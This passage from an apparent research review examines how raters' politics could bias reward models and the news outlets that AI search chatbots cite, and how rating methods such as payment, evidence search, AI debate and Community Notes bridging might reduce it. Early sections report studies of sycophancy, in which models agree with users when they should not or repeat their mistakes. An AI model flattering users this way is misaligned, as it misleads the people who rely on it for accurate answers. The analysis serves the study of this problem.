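On those prompts, choosing the best answer from larger and larger sets made agreement more common, but it made agreement less common on prompts where the reward model favored correction. This supports the mechanism in the worked example, in which the direction of the reward model's bonus determines how optimization changes the answers.

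Sharma and colleagues' results were more mixed. When they used the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistakes. But such repetition became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The reward model also favored truthfulness and other qualities, and which had the most influence depended on how the researchers optimized.

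A chatbot can match outlets to users only if it also responds to what it knows about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question made 14 language models 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they should not have. A related conversation with someone else also increased inappropriate agreement, so the models weren't responding only to the user's identity.

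*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models more often side with a seemingly reliable source than with the user when the two conflict. This would protect accuracy if chatbots judged reliability well, but it would help less if training had already taught them to find the user's favorite outlets and treat them as reliable.

These experiments measured agreement, and none of them varied which outlet an answer cited.

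### The politics of reward models

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models prefer one political side, regardless of the user. The study used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same topic and similar in style and length. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

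A second experiment makes it harder to blame the lean on left-leaning raters. Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts on subjects such as science and common misconceptions. Very little of the material was political, and they removed the political content they found. They trained models of three sizes on each set, and 11 of the 12 still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

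The researchers looked for stylistic habits that might link false statements with right-leaning ones, such as more frequent use of "not". These habits could explain the result for only one of the four sets of facts. The researchers did not determine the cause, but they suggest that the language models may have learned, before any reward training, which topics are politicized.

The lean also varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model scored the right-leaning side higher on taxes, and they leaned left most clearly on subjects such as climate, energy and labor unions. A single score for a reward model's politics would therefore be a poor predictor of how it scores answers on one topic, such as background checks.

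*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups best. For political parties, the average correlation between the models' rankings of the groups was 0.83. The models best matched Americans from the South with less formal education, and people with more extreme political views were among the groups they matched worst.

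These findings don't fit neatly with a general left lean, even though both studies included the reward model UltraRM. Elle used surveys that covered science and personal relationships as well as politics, and measured how closely the models matched people's answers. Fulay and colleagues measured which of two partisan statements scored higher. Because the studies measured different things, both results could be right.

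Elle also tried giving the reward models a description of a person's background before they scored the answers, but most models matched a group's opinions better without it. This counts against the idea that reward models readily tailor scores to a user's stated identity. However, Elle tested reward models from 2023, and one trained on users' ratings of their own conversations might respond to subtler clues.

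### Other causes of tilted citations

Political content in a model's original training text could affect which outlets it cites, whatever its raters think. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, already gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations. The lean was usually milder than in finished chatbots. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that base models started further right and moved left in later training. Both results suggest that later training pushes models left, but they disagree about the starting point.

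That push doesn't have to come from raters' party loyalties. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual goals of such training, including avoiding harm, overlap with left-leaning values. The argument is about principles, and Fulay and colleagues' result for taxes shows that any such overlap doesn't produce the same lean on every issue.

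Left-leaning search results and real differences in outlets' reliability could also tilt citations, and may have done so in the audits of AI search systems. To show that partisan ratings caused a tilt, researchers would have to separate the effect of those ratings from all these other possible causes.

### Tests for a learned preference

The simplest test would apply the outlet swap proposed for raters to a reward model. Researchers could prepare thousands of answers on contested topics, using Fulay and colleagues' paired statements as a template, and compare the scores when only the cited outlet changes. If the reward model scores answers on the Bradley–Terry scale, an average gap of 0.16 in favor of outlet A would match the worked example for a 70-30 pool.

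Some swaps should use outlets from the same political side, or invented ones, to show how much scores change just because a name is longer or less familiar. Others should pair outlets from opposite sides that have similar reliability ratings. If a bonus disappears in those pairs, it probably reflects quality more than politics.

To find a bonus that depends on the user, researchers would repeat the swaps with prompts that reveal different political views. In the worked example, outlet A's answer scores 0.4 higher than outlet B's when the user is on side A and 0.4 lower when the user is on side B. These differences average to zero, so researchers would have to examine the two groups of prompts separately. They should include prompts that only hint at the user's side as well as prompts that state it.

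A gap in either test could have a cause other than the raters. To check, developers could train two reward models from the same language model on the same pairs of answers, one with ratings from Democrats and one with ratings from Republicans. If both models favored CNN equally, partisan disagreement wouldn't be the cause. If they favored opposite outlets, raters' politics would be the likely cause. Few datasets record raters' politics, so developers would probably have to collect new ratings.

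Finally, developers should check what the chatbot does after training. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2.49 million prompts, based on real users' requests, that ask for writing on 212 political issues with neutral, positive and negative framings. The eight chatbots tested took similar stances, and on a subset of 20 issues those stances were closer to Democratic voters' opinions than to Republican voters'. Researchers could give such prompts to a chatbot with web search before and after training it on human ratings, and count how often it cites each outlet.

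Running this last test twice would help separate the possible causes. In one run, the chatbot would have to use the same search results before and after training. In the other, it could search freely.

| What the chatbot has learned to favor | Swapping outlet names | Fixed search results | Free search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outlet's name | Scores change | Citations shift | Citations shift |
| A conclusion or tone that goes with the outlet | Scores stay the same | Citations shift along with the conclusion or tone | Citations shift |
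| Searches that lead to the outlet | Scores stay the same | Little change | Citations shift |

If the tests found a bonus for an outlet's name, developers could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making an unwanted behavior more common. For outlet A in the 70-30 example, that correction equals the learned bonus of 0.16. An outlet's name is easier to detect than agreement, which a chatbot can express through hints and omissions. But the correction would keep outlet A at its original share of 50%, which may not be the right share, and it would not remove a preference for certain conclusions or searches.

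### When a congenial source helps

Citing outlets that users already trust could also help them learn. A Republican who dismisses a finding about background checks when CNN reports it may consider the same finding if Fox reports it.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot based partly on this idea in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*. In a preregistered experiment around the 2024 US presidential election, 1,265 people rated how much they believed true or false statements about immigration, inflation, overpopulation, and fuel and oil. They then saw three responses and could change their ratings. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants, while in the treatment group, one came from a personalized bot.

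The bot first predicted which news sources and style of argument each person would prefer. It then searched more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets on the left, right and center, summarized the relevant material, and rewrote it in the predicted style. Participants who saw the bot's response moved 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. (One table in the paper reverses the two figures, but the text and the other results support this order.)

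Participants also seemed to want more of the bot's responses. When they chose whose responses to see next, 70% of the treatment group followed the bot at least once. The people this group followed also tended to have more accurate beliefs than the people the control group followed.

The experiment can't show that familiar outlets made the difference, because the control group had no bot. Any bot that gave relevant facts might have done as well. Proma and colleagues also report that beliefs moved more when the bot's responses mixed cues from sources with different leanings, which suggests that matching a person's preferred outlets may not be the best approach. A cleaner test would give everyone a bot with the same facts and style and randomly assign whether it cited congenial or uncongenial outlets.

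The researchers also told the bot whether each statement was true, so personalization could affect only how it made the case. A chatbot trained on ratings lacks that advantage. A reward model that has learned to favor outlets its raters like would give the same bonus to a false story as to a true one, and on many contested topics no one could supply a verdict both sides would accept.

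## Ways to make individual raters less partisan

If raters' politics bias a reward model toward certain outlets, one remedy is to make their ratings less partisan before training. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly on people judging claims, headlines and news articles rather than AI answers.

### Hiding the publisher's name

Removing the publisher's name takes away the cue that partisans react to. In the 2020 NewsLens trial, publishers' names accounted for 63% of the gap between ratings of congenial and uncongenial outlets. But without the name, raters also lose some information about how often an outlet gets things right.

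Suppose a rater has no opinion on whether gun deaths fell after a state began to require background checks, and sees two AI answers that disagree. The "yes" answer cites the state's largest newspaper, which gets such facts right 95% of the time. The "no" answer cites a site that imitates a local paper and invents its stories, which turn out to be right 20% of the time.

Only one answer can be right. The chance that the newspaper is right and the site is wrong is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A rater who knows both outlets should therefore be 0.76 / 0.77 ≈ 99% sure of the newspaper's answer. With the names hidden, both passages read like ordinary news stories, and the rater can only guess.

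A partisan who sees the names may still do better than that. A Republican who dislikes the newspaper's politics will choose its answer as long as he trusts it more than a site he has never heard of. He chooses the wrong answer only if he trusts the site more, perhaps because its stories suit his politics.

But if the answers cite CNN and Fox News, and both outlets are equally reliable on the question, the names don't help raters tell which answer is right. Hiding them then removes a source of partisan votes without losing useful information. A developer could try to get the same result more generally by screening out fabricated sites first and then hiding the remaining names, but someone would have to decide which sites to screen out.

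Hiding names also makes citations harder to check. A rater who opens the cited page will see who published it, so the developer would have to show an extract instead, and an extract can mislead by leaving out context. Even if raters can't see the names, a reward model that reads the citations can still learn to favor a source. For example, it can learn to favor CNN if raters prefer answers that support background checks and those answers mostly cite CNN.

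### Paying for accurate answers

Some people answer political questions to support their party, even when they believe something else. A Republican who suspects that a story is false may still call it true because it makes Democrats look bad. Researchers call this expressive responding, or cheerleading. Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to say what they believe, so if payment shrinks the partisan gap, some of the gap probably wasn't sincere.

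Teams led by John Bullock and Markus Prior each published early tests of paying people for accuracy in 2015. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, report that payments have consistently reduced partisan disagreement in such experiments, but by widely varying amounts.

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant test for raters. In four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged whether each of 16 political headlines was accurate. Half the headlines were true, and half suited Democrats while the other half suited Republicans. Some participants could earn up to a dollar, depending on how many they got right.

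In the first experiment, unpaid participants rated an average of 1.91 more congenial headlines than uncongenial ones as true. For paid participants the gap was 1.31, which is 31% smaller. Paid participants also gave more correct answers, 11.01 compared with 10.43. Almost all of the difference came from true headlines that suited the other party, which unpaid participants rated as true 38% of the time and paid participants 52% of the time. Payment didn't make people significantly better at rejecting false headlines.

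That suits a developer whose raters unfairly reject good sources from the other side, but it does little about raters who accept bad sources from their own side.

Rathje and colleagues also report that paying conservatives closed 52% of the gap in accuracy between them and unpaid liberals. Payment improved liberals' answers as well, so paying everyone would shrink the gap by less.

People who were paid for accuracy might have guessed what fact-checkers thought instead of reporting their own beliefs. To test this, the fourth experiment gave some participants a short text instead of payment, saying that most people value accuracy and that sharing false stories damages a person's reputation. Belief in true headlines from the other side rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% among people who were paid. This makes it less likely that guessing explains the whole effect of payment, but participants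 also expected to hear how accurate they had been, so they still had some reason to guess the official answer. The text didn't significantly reduce partisan bias overall.

Payment may also work less well on unfamiliar claims. Stein and colleagues wrote 20 short political statements based on findings in academic journals that few people would know, and altered half to contradict the research. Their 1,344 participants, all liberals or conservatives, couldn't rely on remembered news coverage.

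In the first of three studies, unpaid participants believed 68% of the true statements that suited their politics and 40% of those that didn't. Participants who earned 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 cents for each mistake believed 66% and 47%. Across true and false statements, this incentive reduced partisan bias by 33.5%. In the second study, stakes of $1.50 reduced bias by only 21.6%, and participants lost an average of $7.20 each because of their remaining bias.

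In the third study, people could avoid any risk by marking a statement false, which neither earned nor cost them anything. If partisans had only been using their politics to break ties, they should have done this when they were unsure, especially when wrongly calling a statement true cost more than rightly doing so earned. Considerable bias remained even then. Stein and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement is sincere, since at least two thirds of it remained when people were paid in the first two studies.

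Cheerleading may not explain all of the partisan gap that disappears when raters are paid. Rathje and colleagues' paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline, so they may also have thought harder.

Paying raters for correct judgments is hard on contested topics, which often have no agreed answer key. One option is to pay for correct judgments on the parts of the task that can be checked, such as whether the cited page contains the statistic in the AI answer.

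Paying raters to predict what other people will like would be a poor substitute for paying them to be accurate. In Rathje and colleagues' second experiment, some participants were paid to spot headlines that their own party would like. People paid for accuracy accepted 3.01 more true headlines than false ones, compared with 2.42 for people paid for both tasks, 2.02 for unpaid people and 1.78 for people paid only to predict their party's taste. The last two figures don't differ significantly, but combining the two tasks removed much of the benefit of paying for accuracy. Raters who must judge both an answer's accuracy and how much users will like it may face a similar conflict.

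The third experiment, with 921 people, tested payment with and without publishers' names beside the headlines. Payment seemed to have smaller effects without the names, but the difference wasn't significant and the experiment was too small to settle the matter.

### Considering the opposite

Instructions cost less than bonuses. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested an instruction to consider the opposite. Someone reading a study asks whether they would have judged its methods the same way if it had reached the other conclusion. In two experiments, one on evidence about a social issue and one on impressions of personality, this instruction reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

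The likely reason is that people who already think they are being fair don't know what to change. The question gives them something specific to do. A rater could ask, "Would I trust this institute less if it had found that background checks don't work?"

The question works better for judging a study's methods than for judging an outlet's reliability, which can reasonably depend on what the outlet reports. A rater who followed the instruction strictly would give up that reasonable inference along with the bias. Raters may also stop asking the question after hundreds of comparisons.

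### Looking for evidence first

Raters who have little to go on will rely more on their politics, so a developer could make them look for evidence before they decide. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, tested this on 368 news articles. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how misleading each article was, from 1 to 7, in one of three groups:

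- People in the first group opened the article and rated it.
- People in the second group also searched for outside evidence and submitted a link to the best they found.
- People in the third group did no searching but reviewed up to four of the links that the searchers had submitted, including the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

In each group, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article. The correlation between the liberals' and conservatives' average ratings was 0.82 with no research, 0.88 after searching and 0.90 after reviewing other people's links. Two random groups of 18 searchers would have a correlation of about 0.94, so searching closed around half of the gap between 0.82 and 0.94.

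These correlations measure how similarly liberals and conservatives ranked the articles. They would stay the same if conservatives rated every article a point more misleading than liberals did, so they could miss a general distrust of the media.

The benefit also depended on the articles. On political articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for possible fact-checking, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after searching and 0.79 after reviewing links. On popular stories from mainstream and low-quality sites, it stayed at 0.83 after searching and rose only to 0.85 after reviewing links.

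Searching also made raters agree more with experts. It took about 15 searchers to predict the rating of one of four journalists as well as the average of the other three did. Even 54 people who did no research predicted it less well than two journalists did. Reviewing shared links brought liberals and conservatives slightly closer together than searching did, but large groups of link reviewers predicted the journalists' ratings less well than large groups of searchers did. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same links make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

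The journalists aren't a neutral standard. They searched for evidence using the same form as the searchers, and liberals' ratings matched theirs better than conservatives' did. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects bias among the liberals and journalists or less expertise among the conservatives.

Having raters research each article costs more per rating but not necessarily more for the same quality. Workers earned 50 cents an article without research and a dollar with it. Matching one journalist took about eight workers who did no research or four who did, so the cost was about $4 an article either way.

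A bigger drawback of assigning people to search is losing raters. Only 28% of those assigned to search completed and passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who did no research. The searchers who remained may have been more conscientious from the start, which could explain some of their better ratings.

For AI answers, raters would look for pages other than the ones the chatbot cited, which would use up some of the time that citations were meant to save. It would be quicker to let raters review links found by people from both parties, and this would also protect them from a chatbot that had searched for only one side's evidence.

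### Hearing both sides from AI debaters

An AI system could do the research and present the case for each answer. AI safety researchers have proposed a method called debate for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one is right. The judge hears the best objections to an answer they like without having to think of them.

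*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on beliefs about COVID-19. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics from 650 candidates and asked them to judge whether specific claims were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, cited sources and answered the participant's questions. In others, a single copy argued for one side, and that side was wrong half the time.

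| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for skeptics, so the already small gap between them stayed at about two points. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was large for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for skeptics (p = 0.2).

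Developers who give raters one AI assistant risk misleading them. When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of judges who had started with the right answer still gave it at the end.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, designed a newer experiment so that about half the judges began with a false belief. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics. For instance, a judge who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed might have to decide what US policy toward them had been in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the competing answers.

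Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028), while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed (51.3% to 48.8%). The benefit of debate is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because judges who started at 41.3% could have gained almost nine points just by guessing at random, which would give 50%. The study had 507 participants, about 100 in each of five conditions, so the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about ±10 points.

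Judges' reported confidence helped identify the more accurate judgments. Among people who had read a debate, including some who went on to discuss it in groups, 61.3% were right. Judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer who kept only confident ratings would need several times as many raters for the same number of ratings. On political topics, high confidence might also mainly identify the strongest partisans.

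In both studies, people judged whether claims were true, and neither tested loyalty to a party or an outlet. Debaters also have to cite sources, so a Republican might dismiss the better argument because it relied on CNN. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, roughly as long as a full WebGPT comparison, and a developer would have to add some or all of that to the time raters already spend.

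### Rewording the text

A developer could also remove the wording that irritates one side instead of trying to change the raters. When Feroz and Kunst had a language model reframe headlines from MSNBC, trust in them rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale among conservatives and by 0.16 among liberals. The increase was largest among people who distrusted the media in general, probably the hardest group to win over.

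The reframing sometimes changed what a headline claimed. One original headline called a Trump order on the Civil Rights Act "a license to discriminate". The new version described his stance as "viewed as permitting discrimination", which reports an opinion instead of making an accusation. When 88 conservatives compared the originals with the reframed versions, they said a factual claim had changed in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the simple word swaps that had no effect on trust.

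Changing "background checks reduce gun deaths" to "some see background checks as reducing gun deaths" might please Republican raters, but if the first statement is true, the second tells users less. If raters reward such wording, training will encourage the chatbot to hedge on questions where the parties disagree.

Testing new wording on simulated raters won't reliably show whether it works. Feroz and Kunst had six language models simulate their conservative participants. With all six, the simulated conservatives trusted headlines more when words had been swapped, but the real ones didn't.

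### Showing raters an AI's verdict

Another option is to show raters an AI system's verdict on a claim before they judge it. In the experiment described in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, ChatGPT labeled headlines as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. People's 0-to-10 accuracy ratings followed these labels closely.

Liberals reacted most strongly to negative labels, and conservatives' ratings shifted less, but these differences were small compared with the effect of the labels. Ground News's labels for political lean raised accuracy ratings when a headline matched the reader's politics, but readers discounted the labels when it didn't.

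The results give only weak support for using AI labels to reduce partisanship, because the liberals and conservatives in this experiment showed little partisan bias to begin with. Both groups gave the highest accuracy ratings to headlines from the center. Only moderates clearly preferred headlines that matched their own politics. Every type of label also raised the average accuracy rating, so some people may have treated the presence of a label as a sign of quality.

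The labels create a different problem for training. If raters mostly follow the AI's verdict, the reward model will be trained mostly on the AI's judgments, including any political lean, rather than on the raters' own.

### How the methods compare

Developers can repeat an intervention each time a hired rater compares two answers, so a lasting effect matters less for raters than for newspaper readers. Users who vote on public sites such as Search Arena are harder to influence because they are unpaid, and many would probably leave if they had to do research before voting.

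| Intervention | Size of effect | Persistence | Tested on ratings of AI answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding publishers' names | Removed 63% of the gap between congenial and uncongenial outlets (NewsLens, 2020) | Lasts only while names are hidden | No |
| Paying for accuracy, real headlines | Partisan bias about 30% smaller | Not tested after the session | No |
| Paying for accuracy, unfamiliar claims | Partisan bias 22% to 34% smaller in the first two studies | Not tested after the session | No |
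| Appealing to accuracy without payment | Belief in the other side's true headlines up 9 points; no significant change in overall bias | Not tested after the session | No |
| Considering the opposite | Reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair | Unknown | No |
| Searching for evidence | Liberal–conservative correlation up from 0.82 to 0.88 | Not tested after the task | No |
| Reviewing other people's links | Liberal–conservative correlation up from 0.82 to 0.90 | Not tested after the task | No |
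| AI debate | Accuracy up 7 points on COVID-19 claims and 16 on obscure science | Not tested after the session | No; people judged claims after reading AI arguments |
| Rewording the text | Conservatives' trust up 0.37 points on a seven-point scale | Not tested after the session | No |
| AI accuracy labels | Ratings followed the labels; little partisan bias to reduce | Not tested after the session | No |

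## Combining ratings from a politically divided pool

None of these methods makes raters nonpartisan, so a developer also has to decide how to combine ratings from people who disagree. The simplest way to do this is with a balanced panel, which gives each side equal weight in the average.

### How accurate balanced panels are

In January 2018, Facebook drew criticism for a plan to let readers rate the quality of news sources. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, tested the idea on 1,010 people from Mechanical Turk and 970 from Lucid, a company that supplies survey participants. Participants rated how familiar they were with 60 mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that publish fabricated stories, and how much they trusted each one.

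With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the average trust ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the list ran from major newspapers to fabricated news, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. "If the goal is to remove really bad content, this actually seems quite promising," Rand told MIT News. A developer could use such a panel to screen out fabricated sites before hiding the other publishers' names. The result is much weaker evidence that a panel could tell whether CNN or Fox News is more reliable on guns.

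An outlet's rating also can't separate its good articles from its bad ones. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, therefore asked people to judge individual articles. They used 207 articles from links that Facebook's systems had picked out, often because they seemed likely to be false or were spreading widely. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading the headlines and opening sentences. Half also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers researched all the articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

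The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, and 0.56 on political articles. Eight lay raters, balanced by party and shown the publisher's domain, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. Without the domain, it took 12 raters to get that close. Twenty-two raters who saw the domain had a correlation of 0.66.

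This comparison overstates how well the crowd did, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than any one fact-checker's. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. So 22 people who spent about 36 seconds on each article came close to matching one professional but probably fell short.

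The crowd did best where the fact-checkers agreed. A crowd of 26 raters who saw the domains scored a true article above one that wasn't 86% of the time. The rate was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74% and 78% for the rest. Contested topics probably produce more articles on which fact-checkers disagree.

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced crowd of 26, so a developer would lose little accuracy by including both parties. Showing the publisher's domain improved the crowd's correlation with the fact-checkers by 0.03 to 0.06. In a balanced panel, partisan reactions to a publisher's name may cancel out, leaving the knowledge that both sides share about the site. This is a reason not to hide names from such a panel.

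Raters who know that their answers matter might also lie to help their side. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2019) examined this possibility. According to Allen and colleagues, telling people that their ratings would affect what others saw on social media made little difference to how well they identified trustworthy publishers.

### What averaging cancels

Suppose a careful local newspaper deserves 4 out of 5 for reliability. Most raters have never heard of it, and both sides take off 1.5 points for that. It endorsed a Democrat for mayor, so Democrats add 0.5 points and Republicans subtract 0.5. Democrats then rate it 3 on average and Republicans rate it 2, so a panel with equal numbers of each gives it an average of 2.5.

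The partisan errors have canceled out, but the shared error remains, and recruiting more people won't remove it. A larger panel reduces only the random variation between individuals. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, this variation typically throws off the average of 10 ratings by about 0.3 points and the average of 100 by 0.1. With thousands of raters, the newspaper's average would be very close to 2.5, but it would still include the shared error.

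Allen and colleagues say that people overwhelmingly distrust publishers they don't know, which is unfair to accurate outlets that are new or small. Dropping the ratings of people who don't know an outlet might be fairer to these outlets, but Pennycook and Rand found that it dramatically reduced the crowd's effectiveness. Most fabricated sites are also unfamiliar, so not recognizing a site is useful evidence about it, even though it misleads people about local newspapers.

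Partisan errors cancel completely only if they are equally large on both sides. Allen and colleagues expect them to be roughly equal, but in the three gun-control studies that Ditto and colleagues examined, one side was more biased than the other, and it was not the same side in every study.

### Where averaging fails

Many pools aren't balanced. Suppose 70% of raters are on side A, and they judge two AI answers about background checks. The first answer wins approval from 90% of side A and 10% of side B. The second wins approval from 60% of each side. The first has the higher average:

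0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, against 60%

Weighting the sides equally reverses the ranking of the first two answers, because the first answer's average falls to 50%. But a third answer that 90% of side A and 40% of side B approve averages 65% even with equal weights, so it ranks above the second answer although most of side B rejects it.

A developer also has to know which side each rater is on. Search Arena didn't record its users' politics, and a person's party doesn't reliably predict their view on a particular issue. Bridging, which scores an item by its approval among people who usually disagree, can avoid this problem by inferring people's sides from their earlier ratings.

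### How Community Notes scores a correction

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, in which volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems. In the early days of Community Notes, when it was called Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful" to be published. Under that rule, a side that cast 90% of a note's ratings could get it published without any support from the other side, while a note that 60% of each side found helpful would fail.

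Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. A rating counts as 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the system later added 0.5 for somewhat helpful. The algorithm tries to predict every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the global mean, which reflects how often people rate notes as helpful overall.
- i_u is the rater's intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
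- f_u and f_n are the factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both have the same sign and negative if they don't.
- i_n is the note's intercept, the helpfulness left over after the other terms have explained what they can.

The algorithm's only input is a large table of who rated which note and how. It uses matrix factorization, which looks for the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty that keeps the values small. People who consistently agree with each other end up with similar factors, so the factor comes to represent whichever division best explains the ratings.

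Suppose raters on side A have a factor of +0.5, raters on side B have −0.5, everyone is equally lenient (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.15. Two notes get the same approval as the first two AI answers. Leaving out the penalty, the first note has to satisfy both of these equations:

0.9 = 0.15 + i_n + 0.5 × f_n (side A)

0.1 = 0.15 + i_n − 0.5 × f_n (side B)

The first note has an intercept of 0.35 and a factor of 0.8, because the model attributes side A's enthusiasm to the factor. The second note has an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of zero. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X typically sets the threshold for publication at an intercept of 0.40. Only the second note therefore appears under the post, although the first has the higher average rating in a 70-30 pool.

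The 70-30 split doesn't appear in the equations. In this simple case, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' approval, minus μ, however many raters each side has. Bridging of this kind therefore does much the same job as a balanced panel without asking anyone's party, and it has the same weakness with the third answer:

| Approval from side A and side B | Average, 70-30 pool | Average, balanced panel | Note intercept | Lower of the two sides |
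|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 66% | 50% | 0.35 | 10% |
| 60% and 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.45 | 60% |
| 90% and 40% | 75% | 65% | 0.50 | 40% |

The broadly approved answer ranks first only in the last column. X's full system has further checks that could stop a lopsided note, such as a higher threshold for notes that surprisingly many raters call incorrect, given their usual ratings.

X publishes its Community Notes rules and changes them often. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) added a rule that marks a note as not helpful if it has at least three raters with positive factors and three with negative factors, its average rating is 0.4 or less on both sides, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less. To reduce the number of notes that appear briefly and then vanish, another rule makes every note wait at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and up to 180 minutes if a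 second model predicts that it will lose its status. Community Notes says that matrix factorization still determines the final status in every case.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the original algorithm on representative samples of Twitter users. It selected notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful more consistently than notes chosen by the 84% rule. People who read the selected notes were also less likely to agree with a misleading post's claims, by about as much as people who read professional fact-checks in recent large studies. The researchers worked at Twitter, so independent replications would be stronger evidence.

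### The sources that notes cite

Notes usually link to evidence, so ratings of notes also show how people respond to sources. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analyzed 41,128 notes written between October 2022 and June 2023 and about 2.8 million ratings of them. Nearly 89% of the notes contained a link.

The odds of a helpful vote were 2.33 times higher for notes with a link, after accounting for the note's length and tone, the author of the post, and other differences. That would raise a 50% chance of a helpful vote to 70%. A link was by far the strongest predictor in the study. Contributors who add links may also write more careful notes, so the link itself probably accounts for only part of the difference. In Li and Aral's randomized experiment, references increased trust only slightly.

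Having a source mattered more than what kind it was. Links to fact-checking sites such as Snopes raised the odds of a helpful vote by about 30%, links to public authorities by 19% and links to media outlets by 9%. Links to encyclopedias made no significant difference.

Solovev and Pröllochs also looked up each site's political bias on Media Bias/Fact Check, which had ratings for about half of the links. A note that linked to a highly biased site, such as Breitbart, was about 10% less likely to get a helpful vote than one that linked to a site with little bias, such as Reuters. They conclude that the rating system penalizes one-sidedness.

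That conclusion is hard to extend to contested topics. On political posts, a source's bias had no significant effect on a note's rated helpfulness. Raters may not care about bias there, or partisans may reward their own side's biased sources and punish the other side's, so that the effects cancel. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it uses only each note's total votes. For the same reason, it describes raters better than it describes the bridging algorithm, which combines those votes differently.

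Among notes with a rated source, about 52% cited left-leaning sources, 14% right-leaning ones and 34% neutral ones. Besides Twitter, the most cited sites were Wikipedia, the Associated Press and Snopes. But raters were slightly harsher on left-leaning biased sources than on right-leaning ones, so the votes aren't evidence that raters were pushing contributors toward the left. Contributors who want to correct a claim may simply find more usable articles in outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check places left of center, as AI search systems seem to.

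Contributors also choose which posts to rate, and research cited by Wojcik and colleagues shows that they tend to pick posts written from the opposing political perspective. The number of corrections each party receives therefore depends partly on who volunteers, not only on who posts more falsehoods. A developer can avoid this by assigning answers to raters at random.

### Few notes pass

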